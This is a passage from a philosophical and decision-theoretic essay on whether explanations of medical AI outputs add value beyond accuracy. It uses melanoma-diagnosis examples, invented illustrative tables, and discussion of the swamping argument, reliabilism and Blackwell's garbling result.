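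*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) raises the more extreme possibility of giving oncologists a hypnotic explanation, if the goal is simply to get more of them to trust an AI system's diagnoses. The paper treats this as a problem for any theory that judges explanations by their usefulness to the listener. Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 can't say that deceiving the doctor is bad in itself, only that it would probably lead to worse decisions in other cases, when the output is incorrect.

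The fourth case reverses the third. The lesion is a melanoma, but the screen shows "nevus", with a faithful explanation that the system relied on the lesion's even colour. One doctor has felt a hard lump under the skin, which no photograph could show. She sees that the system relied only on colour and orders a biopsy. Another doctor, who hasn't touched the lesion, finds the even colour reassuring and sends the patient home. Both doctors had a faithful explanation, but only the first had other evidence to weigh against it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) allows for this in its mathematical model of decisions. In the model, an explanation depends only on the system's input and prediction, while a clinician may also observe features of the patient that the system never receives.

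The last case is the hardest for the argument. The doctor thinks the lesion is a mole, and the screen shows "melanoma". Without an explanation, she would trust her own judgement and send the patient home. But the explanation leads her to look inside the outline, where she sees thick branched lines she had missed. She removes the lesion, which turns out to be a melanoma. She wanted a correct decision, the explanation was a means to it, and she followed a correct output. The premises therefore all seem true, even though the explanation kept her from leaving a cancer untreated.

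But "adds nothing" can mean two things. It can mean that her decision is no better than that of a colleague who followed the same output without an explanation. This is true, just as a good espresso is no better for having come from a good machine. It can also mean that she would have decided equally well without the explanation, which is false here. To reach that stronger conclusion, premise 3 would have to say that the output is correct and that the user would follow it with or without an explanation. The argument would then be sound wherever its premises were true, but it would show little more than that an explanation has no effect on a decision it doesn't change.

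### What the doctor doesn't know yet

Each of these cases begins by stating whether the output is correct, much as Socrates tells Meno that the second guide's opinion is true. But the doctor must decide days before the biopsy result comes back. According to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, users who can't examine the reasons for a recommendation can judge it only by their own expertise and by outside information such as accuracy figures. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every lesion, so it can't help the doctor identify the five in 100 that the system gets wrong.

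Suppose she did know that the output "melanoma" was correct. She would then know that the lesion was a melanoma, so neither the explanation nor the output would help her diagnose it. The swamping argument fits her situation only when she no longer needs the system. This is what we would expect from Brown's account of signs, if an explanation is a sign of whether the output is correct.

Many explanations may be poor signs of whether an AI's output is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the AI's recommendation, and that they rarely do this efficiently. Written steps for finding the perimeter of a triangle let the user check the answer even if the model reached it in some other way, so an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful for checking. An outline on a photograph usually doesn't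 help a doctor check a diagnosis, because she still has to make the diagnosis herself to find out whether the system was right.

### One explanation and a policy of explaining

Once the biopsy result is back, we can ask whether a particular explanation helped the doctor decide correctly. It helped if it turned a wrong decision into a right one, did harm if it turned a right decision into a wrong one, and made no difference if the doctor would have made the same decision without it. A clinic choosing software has to ask instead whether always showing explanations will improve its doctors' decisions across all their future patients. It can't show explanations only when they will help, because nobody knows in advance which cases those are.

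Courts face a similar choice about defence lawyers. A lawyer may make no difference to the trial of a guilty person any jury would have convicted, but a court can't reserve lawyers for the innocent. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) uses trials to illustrate the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. On that view, the lawyer's value comes from what lawyers do for trials in general.

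The value of a policy of explaining is easy to write down when the user has only two options, so that rejecting an incorrect output gives a correct decision. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *r* the share of correct outputs that the user follows, and *w* the share of incorrect outputs that she follows. Her share of correct decisions is *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*). If explanations change *r* by Δ*r* and *w* by Δ*w*, the policy changes that share by

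*a*Δ*r* − (1 − *a*)Δ*w*.

When the system is always right and the user would follow every output anyway, explanations do not improve the user's decisions, as the swamping argument implies. In other cases, their effect on decisions depends on how the user responds to them.

At a hypothetical clinic for high-risk patients, the system labels 1,000 lesions "nevus" (mole). Of these, 950 are moles and 50 are melanomas. For each lesion, the doctor either accepts the label and sends the patient home or rejects it and orders a biopsy. The table compares four policies, using invented figures.

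| What the doctor sees | Needless biopsies | Missed melanomas | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | 50 | 30 | 920 |
| The label and explanations that help her spot errors | 50 | 10 | 940 |
| The label and explanations that halve her rejections, right or wrong | 25 | 40 | 935 |
| The label and explanations that always persuade her | 0 | 50 | 950 |

The explanations that help the doctor spot errors changed 20 of her 1,000 decisions. In hindsight, they added nothing to the other 980, but she found the 20 extra melanomas only because the screen showed her all 1,000 explanations. Reading them at a minute each took her nearly 17 hours, which seems worthwhile for finding 20 more cancers.

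The policy that produces the most correct decisions is to always persuade the doctor, because she is wrong more often than right when she overrules the system. The hypnotic explanation would therefore rank first, even though the clinic would miss every melanoma in the group. Compared with explanations that help her spot errors, it spares 50 patients a needless biopsy but leaves 40 more patients with an untreated cancer. Anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than 1.25 needless biopsies should prefer the explanations that help her spot errors. So "a correct decision" in premise 1 is too crude a description of what a doctor wants, since she also cares which mistakes she makes.

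The value of the policy also depends on who supplies the explanations. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post, reports a distinction between settings where the supplier and the user both want accurate explanations and settings where their interests conflict. A lender that has to explain why it refused a loan has little incentive to give its real reasons, because applicants could use them to make small changes and get a different result. Rejected applicants could therefore receive an explanation every time and learn little from it.

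### Which premises the critics reject

Much of the research on AI-assisted decisions concerns premise 3, that the output is correct and the user follows it. Buijsman argues that nobody can infer the quality of final decisions from a system's accuracy alone, because people reject correct outputs and follow incorrect ones. If he is right, the swamping argument doesn't cover many real uses of AI. Even then, explanations would help only if they made users follow more correct outputs or fewer incorrect ones, without doing as much harm in the other direction. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer a less accurate but explainable process.

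Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, would reject premise 2, that an explanation has value only as a means to a correct decision. He accepts that explanations can serve fairness, trust and accountability, but argues that they are also valuable in themselves because unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. Swamping doesn't affect this value, since it doesn't depend on a further end. A sceptic could reply that explanations are then still a means to protecting people's dignity. Even if so, premise 2 is false, because dignity is a different end from a correct decision. But even if Colaner is right, explanations might not improve the dermatologist's diagnoses.

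An explanation can also help with later decisions. Robbins describes chess grandmasters who comment on live games with the help of a computer. When the program recommends a strong move, they ask each other about the idea behind it. Knowing the idea wouldn't make the move stronger, but it could help them find a similar move in their next game. The case closely resembles that of Goldman and Olsson's driver, who benefits from a reliable navigation system at the second fork in the road.

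Critics can also reject premise 1, because some users want more than a correct decision. Boge discusses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists who study protein folding want to know which forces determine a protein's shape, how the protein folds so quickly, and how to work out the shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold2 solves only the last of these problems. That may be enough for a chemist who needs the shape to design a drug, but not for a biologist who wants to understand folding, however accurate the prediction is. Other critics argue that people should be able to understand and challenge decisions about their lives even if the outcomes would be the same. Buijsman reviews several of these arguments.

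Carter and Jarvis's doubts about swamping in epistemology apply to premise 4, but critics of opaque AI don't need to settle them. The critics can accept that a means adds no value once its end has been achieved and still point out that the doctor doesn't know whether the end has been achieved.

### Accuracy is swamped too

The swamping argument works equally well against accuracy, so people who think that accurate systems don't need explanations can't rely on it. The doctor wants a correct decision, and a system's accuracy is valuable to her only as a means to one. If this output is correct and she follows it, the system's accuracy adds nothing. A 95% accurate system would be no better than one that labels lesions at random, whenever both gave the right label. Reliability was one of the original targets of the swamping problem in epistemology.

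Nobody would buy the random system because of this argument. A clinic has to choose a system before it knows which outputs will be correct, and the accurate one will be right far more often. This is a good reason to care about accuracy, but it applies to choosing a policy, not to judging a single output. Anyone who gives this reason has to judge explanations the same way, by how they affect decisions across all the cases in which users see them.

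Shah's appeal to nine correct predictions in ten already concerns how reliable the procedure is. Buijsman likewise reads the philosophical defences of opaque systems as claiming that a procedure is justified if it leads to the right outcome often enough, though he notes that none of their authors puts it that way. These defences depend on whether a good enough track record gives the doctor sufficient reason to follow an output that she can't check.

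## Whether proven accuracy is enough to justify reliance

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to prescribe both drugs because patients who took them got better. Several philosophers think that a dermatologist can likewise be justified in relying on an AI system if careful testing has shown that its diagnoses are usually right, even though nobody can say why it labelled a particular lesion "melanoma".

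### Medicine without theory

Alex London gave a well-known version of this argument in 2019. As Buijsman summarises it, London points out that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work and that people explain their decisions imperfectly, so he sees no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard. He also argues that where little is known about the causes of a disease, preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones will lead to missed diagnoses and needless tests.

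A plausible theory can also do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. It took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. Their patients would have been better off if surgeons had relied less on the explanation and tested the operation sooner.

London's argument counts against choosing an 85% accurate system that doctors can follow over a 95% accurate one, but it gives no reason to withhold explanations from users of the more accurate system. This choice may also be less common than London assumes. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate methods and was as easy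 to read as an ordinary clinical score.

Critics of opaque systems often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Patients could have died if a hospital had used these predictions to decide who needed intensive care. London replies that the predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that nobody should use a system for a decision on which it hasn't been tested. This is a good rule, but someone has to notice that the hospital's decision differs from the one in the test. They can notice this quickly if they see that the system treats asthma as a sign of low risk.

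### Is there a double standard?

If doctors can't fully explain their own judgements, it may seem unfair to demand explanations from AI. A dermatologist may sense that a lesion looks wrong and find her reasons afterwards. Ross (2022) describes a disagreement about this in *AI and the expert*. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that proposed regulations would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people, and that this standard is higher than necessary. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think a higher standard for AI is appropriate.

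Ross suggests comparing AI with experts instead of with ordinary people. A family is right to leave home when forecasters predict a hurricane, even if none of them could follow the forecasters' reasoning. A patient is likewise right to take her doctor's advice, even though she would need something like medical training to understand the reasoning fully.

But other forecasters can check the reasoning behind a hurricane warning, which is part of why the public can trust it. There may be nobody who can check an opaque system's reasoning. The dermatologist is also an expert, so her position is less like the patient's than like that of a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion. She would expect to be able to ask the colleague whether he had considered the patient's age.

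Buijsman accepts that people explain themselves imperfectly, but points out that others can still examine their reasons when deciding whether to agree. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes appeal courts that work this way. An appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made errors, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. Babic and colleagues conclude that AI decisions need a good justification, which may have little to do with what happened inside the system. Buijsman thinks the reasons behind an output would help users evaluate it. Both views assume that people can tell good reasons from bad ones, which is less certain when a system produces convincing reasons for wrong outputs.

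The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Cinà and colleagues add that medicine already expects more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists can operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the operator needs to control. But an operator can know how a machine tends to fail without knowing why it produced a particular image. The radiography example supports teaching dermatologists the typical errors of their AI system, but it doesn't show that they need an explanation with every output.

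### Other ways to reach the same ends

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justification or preventing discrimination, and that there are other ways to achieve those goals. Like the swamping argument, hers treats explanations as having only instrumental value, but it applies whether or not the output is correct.

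According to Buijsman, Krishnan discusses three such purposes, one of which is to justify a user's belief in the output. Krishnan replies, as a reliabilist would, that a sufficiently reliable process already justifies the belief. She also doubts that describing a system's inner workings would justify anything. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who, when asked why she gave an answer, describes how her neurons are firing.

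Explanations are also meant to reveal discrimination. Krishnan thinks that comparing a system's outcomes for different groups is enough, and for some kinds of discrimination it may work better than an explanation. Ross notes that an applicant's postcode and university can together stand in for race. An explanation that mentioned only the postcode might look harmless, while a table of loan approvals by race would show the disparity.

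Comparing outcomes between groups works less well when nobody knows which groups to compare. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent algorithm that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always make people trust it more. The example also shows why understanding is useful, because people who could see this rule would have a good reason to object to it. A comparison of outcomes by race, sex and age might never reveal the rule.

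The third job is to help users combine their own judgement with the system's. Krishnan suggests that users need to know only which features the system considered. This would be enough for the dermatologist who feels a hard lump that no photograph could show. She can learn once that the system uses only photographs, and doesn't need an explanation for every patient. Knowing this would help her less if she and the system disagreed about the same photograph. Buijsman is also sceptical, because experiments that showed users which features mattered most have found little or no improvement in their decisions.

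### Computational reliabilism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend opaque medical AI with a theory called computational reliabilism. According to this theory, people are justified in believing an AI system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, hospital staff who use a system called dose-AI to calculate chemotherapy doses are justified in trusting those doses because the system is reliable, even though none of them can follow the calculation.

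Under the formal definition, which Durán developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been right so far by luck. Goldman and Olsson make a very similar point about the driver with a reliable navigation system. This is a weak requirement, because a system that was right 60% of the time would meet it when compared with one that was right 50%. Whether anyone should trust dose-AI therefore depends on evidence that it is reliable enough for chemotherapy.

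Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether the results reflect core features of the model or are artefacts of, say, a poor simplification.
- **Track record:** earlier implementations have succeeded or failed.
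- **Expert knowledge:** specialists evaluate the system and its results.

In later work that Buijsman quotes, Durán applies these standards to how people specify, code, use and maintain an algorithm. Meeting them takes much more than a high score on a test set. A system that predicts from photographs of faces who is a criminal could do well in testing and still be unreliable in Durán's sense, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

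Experts can reject the face system as soon as they learn what it takes as input. A melanoma classifier that responds to rulers is harder to reject, because its input is a photograph of the skin, which is a sensible basis for a diagnosis. An expert can object only after discovering that the ruler matters, which requires an explanation or an experiment that gives the same information. Explanations therefore still seem useful under the demanding definition of reliability, though mainly to the people who test a system before doctors use it.

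Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They say that transparency, or information about a system's inner workings, could be another indicator of reliability. In one passage they call it necessary, and Véliz and colleagues ask how this fits with Durán and Jongsma's main claim that trust doesn't require it. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma maintain that their theory doesn't require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings. They add that their list of indicators wasn't meant to be complete and could include measures of how uncertain a system is about its output.

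Reliabilists also argue against relying on explanations. A heat map usually comes from a second algorithm, which the doctor may understand no better than the first. If she can't trust an opaque system without an explanation, she would need another explanation before she could trust the heat map. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks only transparency can justify trust. But reliabilists can't use it to dismiss explanations altogether, because if testing can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic system, it can also justify trust in an opaque method of explaining one. The pixel-scrambling experiment in the 2024 melanoma study was such a test.

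### Reliable where, and for how long?

A system that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge this, citing Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. The melanoma classifier that lost almost ten points of balanced accuracy at a new clinic had the same problem.

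Reliability can also change over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear, the algorithm correctly treats their postcode as a sign of serious disease. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may still do so, and patients may have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them.

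These errors would be hard to notice, because it is hard to tell whether a tumour was dangerous once a surgeon has removed it. Véliz and colleagues think that the reliability indicators would not reveal the overtreatment, and that only randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, would. Durán could reply that a system with such an outdated assumption has not been properly maintained. But the hospital would still need a way to find out that the assumption was outdated.

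According to Cinà and colleagues, trials have limits too, because they are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. They think developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before testing them on patients, and that hospitals don't have to choose between testing a system and explaining it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, agrees that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work elsewhere. He prefers models that are interpretable by design to explanations added afterwards.

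### From a justified belief to a justified decision

Durán and Jongsma conclude that a justified belief in an algorithm's output is necessary for acting on it, but not sufficient. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never develop the infection. Both groups can believe the algorithm's output and say that they are putting safety first.

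Explaining the algorithm wouldn't resolve this disagreement. The doctors need to know how likely the infection is, how dangerous waiting would be and how harmful the antibiotics are. They might still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

The case is different when the algorithm recommends a treatment, because the recommendation may already depend on a judgement about values. Véliz and colleagues give the example of an opaque system that recommends chemotherapy. The patient can't tell whether the system gave more weight to a long life or to avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such systems rank several suitable treatments, so that the patient can choose according to her own values. That would help, though the ranking may still favour a long life.

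Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares two views about when a doctor can use opaque outputs. On the Explanation View, the doctor must have an explanation of why the system produced the output. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. The views conflict when a system has met those standards but its outputs come without explanations.

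Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that a doctor and patient make together. He borrows a case from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and that the system is very accurate, but can't explain why it recommends this operation over the alternatives. Holm thinks this isn't enough information for them to make the decision together. He allows that validation may be enough for other medical decisions.

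Holm is right that the woman deserves a better answer. But she seems to need a reason for the operation, such as evidence that it makes the cancer less likely to return in patients like her. Her doctor might find this evidence in clinical trials without knowing how the system works, and a heat map of her scan wouldn't provide it. Durán and Jongsma similarly think doctors need to be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. The case is a good objection to the Validation View, but it doesn't establish the Explanation View, because the woman might be missing something other than an explanation of the output.

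### Accurate systems and inaccurate decisions

Buijsman's main objection doesn't depend on patients' values. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, and replies that a system's accuracy is not the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. (He also gives other arguments for explanations, based on autonomy and legitimacy.)

One of Buijsman's examples is a 2023 experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They first answered alone, then saw the output of an 86% accurate system and could change their answers. They earned extra money for each correct answer. Buijsman reports that participants were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it, and that when they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. He concludes that the system made no difference because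 people didn't follow it.

This can't be the whole explanation. Participants who ignored the system completely would have stayed at 55.5%, and those who sometimes followed an 86% accurate system should have improved. Because there are only two possible answers, one side is right in every disagreement. Suppose the participants are right in a share *h* of cases, the system is right in a share *a*, and participants switch to its answer in a share *s* of disagreements, whether or not it is correct. Their accuracy then changes by

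*s*(*a* − *h*).

The reported figures give 0.28 × (0.86 − 0.555), a gain of about 8.5 percentage points. For accuracy to fall by 1.6 points instead, the system would have to be right on only about half of the reviews. So either participants were much more willing to accept wrong outputs than correct ones, or the system was far less accurate on the reviews they saw than it was overall. The second seems more likely, since researchers who study reliance sometimes include extra errors to see how people respond. If that happened here, the experiment shows that people failed to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but not that an accurate system failed to help them.

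Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 study of recruiters is better evidence for Buijsman's argument. In it, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less often, which suggests they were checking less.

A more accurate system could lead to worse decisions if recruiters checked its outputs less carefully. Suppose each system assesses 100 candidates and recruiters never overrule a correct output. The weaker system makes 25 errors and recruiters catch 15, so 10 remain. The better system makes 15 errors, but recruiters have relaxed and catch only three, so 12 remain. The better system produces worse decisions in this way only if the share of errors that recruiters miss rises by more than two thirds.

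Lower effort doesn't explain all of the study's results. Experienced recruiters were more likely to think independently. They tended to perform better with the weaker system, but worse with the 85% accurate system and especially with one that was always right. With a perfect system, every disagreement is a mistake by the recruiter. An explanation that encouraged recruiters to think for themselves could therefore improve some recruiters' decisions and worsen others'.

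Telling users how accurate a system is may not help much either. Buijsman describes an experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues in which participants told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate agreed with it 75% of the time. The participants weren't professionals, and doctors might respond differently. But if a validated accuracy figure is supposed to justify relying on a system, it is worrying that such a large difference in the figure changed people's behaviour so little.

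Durán and Jongsma would answer that doctors need training to recognise unreasonable outputs and avoid relying on a system too much. But the training has to be good. Buijsman cites a study in which management consultants who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave worse answers to a business problem than those who worked without it. The drop was 16% for consultants without training and 29% for those given brief training in using the model.

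These studies support Buijsman's claim that a system's accuracy doesn't determine the accuracy of decisions. They don't show that explanations would solve the problem, because none of them compared users who saw explanations with users who saw only the outputs. Recruiters who had stopped paying attention might not have read an explanation. Checking their work or hiding the output until they had made their own assessment might have helped more. Buijsman acknowledges that most experiments with explanations have found little improvement, but suggests the explanations were too poor for users to really understand the systems. He also thinks it may be better to give AI a different role, such as suggesting which tests to run.

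Buijsman's second argument based on outcomes is that explanations could help developers correct errors and so improve later decisions. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose without an explanation. He admits that even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a precise repair, since developers can often do little except retrain the system on different data.

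Defenders of opaque systems can accept most of this and ask for better tests. London wants trials that compare AI systems with standard care on patient outcomes, and supporters of the Validation View whom Holm quotes also want evidence that patients do better. If dermatology clinics with an opaque system missed fewer melanomas than clinics without it, that result would already reflect the correct outputs doctors ignored and the errors they failed to catch. It would justify using the system even if doctors used it imperfectly. To find out whether explanations would reduce missed melanomas further, the trial would need a third group of clinics using the same system with explanations.

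## What an explanation is worth to an ideal decision-maker

A trial that compared clinics with and without explanations would measure how much the explanations helped the doctors who took part, but not how much they could have helped. If the difference were small, the explanations might have contained little useful information, or the doctors might have missed most of what was useful. Decision theory can help separate these possibilities because it shows how well someone could do by making the best use of all the information.

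### The value of a signal

Calculating what a piece of information is worth requires first specifying the decision. Suppose one in ten lesions at a clinic is a melanoma. The two possible states of the world are melanoma and mole, and the two possible actions are doing a biopsy and sending the patient home. A utility function scores each combination of state and action, giving 0 to a correct decision, −1 to a needless biopsy and −20 to a missed melanoma.

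A doctor who knew only the one-in-ten figure would have to treat everyone alike. Over 1,000 patients, sending everyone home would miss 100 melanomas and score −2,000. Biopsying everyone would score −900, so that is her best policy.

A signal is anything she observes before acting that may be informative about the state. Suppose she gets a system that correctly identifies 95% of melanomas and 95% of moles. It flags 95 melanomas and 45 moles. If she biopsies only those, she does 45 needless biopsies and misses five melanomas, for a score of −145. The signal's value of information is the improvement in her score, which is 755, or about 0.76 per patient.

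In general, the best expected score for someone who sees a signal *V* is

*R*(*V*) = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *v*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

For each value *v* of the signal *V*, the ideal decision-maker works out the probability of each state *s* and picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility *u*. *R*(*V*) is the average of these highest expected utilities over the values of the signal. The value of *V* is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅), where *R*(∅) is the highest expected utility she can get with no signal.

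This value depends on the decision as well as the signal. The 860 lesions that the system doesn't flag include five melanomas. A doctor who thought missing one melanoma was worse than 171 needless biopsies would biopsy those lesions too. No output could change her decision, so the system would be worth nothing to her even though it is right 95% of the time.

Free information can't lower an ideal decision-maker's expected score, because she can always ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reviews the best-known proof, which I. J. Good published in 1967. Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in Hosiasson's neglected 1931 paper. But the guarantee covers only people who use information perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that real users may misinterpret an AI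 system's advice or give it too much or too little weight. An explanation can therefore make their decisions worse.

### Why the ideal doctor learns nothing

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman treat an explanation as a signal in this sense. Write *X* for the system's inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, *Ŷ* for its output and *Z* for the explanation. Many explanation methods compute *Z* from *X* and *Ŷ*. When they do, an ideal agent who already has the inputs and the output gains nothing from the explanation:

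*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

An ideal doctor might order a biopsy whenever the system outputs "nevus" but its heat map highlights the edge of the lesion. Without the heat map, she would still have the photograph and the output, and she knows how the software turns them into a heat map, so she could work out what it would have shown and act exactly as before. The same is true of any other policy that uses the explanation, so losing the explanation can't lower her score. Having it can't lower her score either, since she could ignore it. Her score must therefore be the same with or without it.

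The result follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. A garbling of a signal is the output of any process, random or not, that uses the signal but has no other access to the state. Blackwell showed that a garbling is never worth more than the original signal, whatever the decision. A heat map is a garbling of the photograph and the output, because the software that draws it has no access to the biopsy result. The result therefore holds for all utilities, and for both faithful and unfaithful explanations.

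The same argument applies to the system's output. The system computes *Ŷ* from the inputs, so *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*) = *R*(*X*). An ideal doctor who has the photograph gains nothing from the system's diagnosis, even if the system is 99% accurate. If the result were a reason to stop showing explanations, it would be an equally good reason to switch off the system. The result does show that such an explanation can improve a user's decisions only if she falls short of the ideal in some way.

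### How real users differ

Unlike the ideal doctor, a real user often doesn't have all of the system's inputs. A loan officer may see an applicant's score but not the 100 features behind it, so an explanation that names three of them gives him new information. Users can also have evidence that the system lacks, like the hard lump that a photograph couldn't show. Guo and colleagues check for this by giving an ideal agent people's decisions along with the system's inputs. If the agent performs better with those decisions, the people knew something that the inputs didn't contain, and the estimate of the best possible performance has to be raised.

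The ideal doctor also knows, for every photograph she might see, how likely it is that the lesion is a melanoma, so she has no use for four old photographs with their biopsy results. A real dermatologist has seen perhaps a few thousand lesions, and the four photographs may include a type she has rarely seen.

Finally, the ideal doctor can reason without limit. In standard information theory, processing a signal can never add information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and by their measure computation can create information. If someone scrambled the pixels of a photograph by a known rule, the ideal doctor could still diagnose the lesion equally well, but a real doctor would need a computer to unscramble the photograph first. AI outputs are useful to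 people largely because they spare them processing they couldn't do themselves. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the same conflict in theories of machine learning, where classical results seem to imply that synthetic training data can't add anything of value.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect user whom an explanation might help. The first is misinformed because she misses some of the information in the inputs, like a doctor who overlooks the thick branched lines in a photograph of a lesion. An explanation can help her if she finds it easier to diagnose from the explanation than from the photograph. The second user has the right information but doesn't reliably choose the best action, perhaps because she is short of time. An explanation can help her judge how likely the AI's output is to be correct, and so how much weight to give it.

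They suggest the second user might do this by checking whether the highlighted features are the ones she would have relied on herself. This check is quick and would expose a classifier that relied on a ruler. But it would pass a wrong output with a conventional-looking explanation and fail a correct output based on a sign she had never learned.

Both users need some prior knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about skin lesions or about how often the system is right can't learn anything from an outline. She would need to be told the probability that the output is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI.

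### A system that reads scanner marks

To see how much these differences can matter, suppose a doctor has to classify lesions as "melanoma" or "mole", and an AI system classifies 90 out of 100 correctly. In 80 of the cases, the system bases its answer on the lesion and is always right. In the other 20, it bases its answer on a mark left by the scanner and is right only half the time. By herself, the doctor correctly classifies 70% of the lesions in each group.

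| Correct decisions in 100 cases | System reads the lesion (80 cases) | System reads the mark (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Doctor follows every output | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Doctor knows which case applies | 80 | 14 | 94 |

Without an explanation, the doctor does best by following every output. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the two disagree on 34 of every 100 lesions, and the system is right on 27 of those. If an explanation shows her each time whether the system based its output on the lesion or the mark, she can follow the outputs based on the lesion and use her own judgement on the rest, which raises her accuracy from 90% to 94%. She departs from the output on ten of the 20 marked images, and is right on seven of those and wrong on three.

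The ideal doctor would gain nothing from the explanation, because she could work all this out from the photograph. The real doctor gains because at least one of the assumptions does not hold for her. She may be examining the patient's skin and never see the scanner's file. She may see the mark without knowing that it misleads the system. Or she may have all the information she needs but not have a week to work through it.

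If the system relies on the mark in a share *q* of cases and is right in a share *c* of those, while the user is right in a share *h* of them, knowing which case applies raises her accuracy by

*q*(*h* − *c*),

provided that *h* is larger than *c*. Here that is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. If *h* is smaller than *c*, she should keep following the output, and the explanation is worth nothing to her. A doctor who was right about only 40% of the marked images, but overruled the system on them anyway, would lose two points.

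A confidence score of 100% for the first group and 50% for the second would have helped the doctor as much as the explanation did. If she could see the mark herself, a single warning about it on her first day would have been enough. The example shows that explaining the outputs of a 90% accurate system can improve decisions, but a clinic might get the same improvement in a simpler way.

### Three values of an explanation

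Guo and colleagues define three values that researchers can compare. The theoretical value is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), the best possible score using all of the inputs minus the best possible score without any information about the individual case. If half the lesions in the scanner example are melanomas, and a perfect reading of the photograph always gives the correct diagnosis, the theoretical value is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points.

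An explanation might help people extract information from the inputs, and its theoretical value is the most they could extract. The ideal agent reaches that maximum without an explanation. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, stresses that the maximum is a property of the task. Replacing heat maps with counterfactuals doesn't change it. If even someone who read the photographs perfectly would be right only 52% of the time, researchers can't learn much about any kind of explanation from that task and should pick another.

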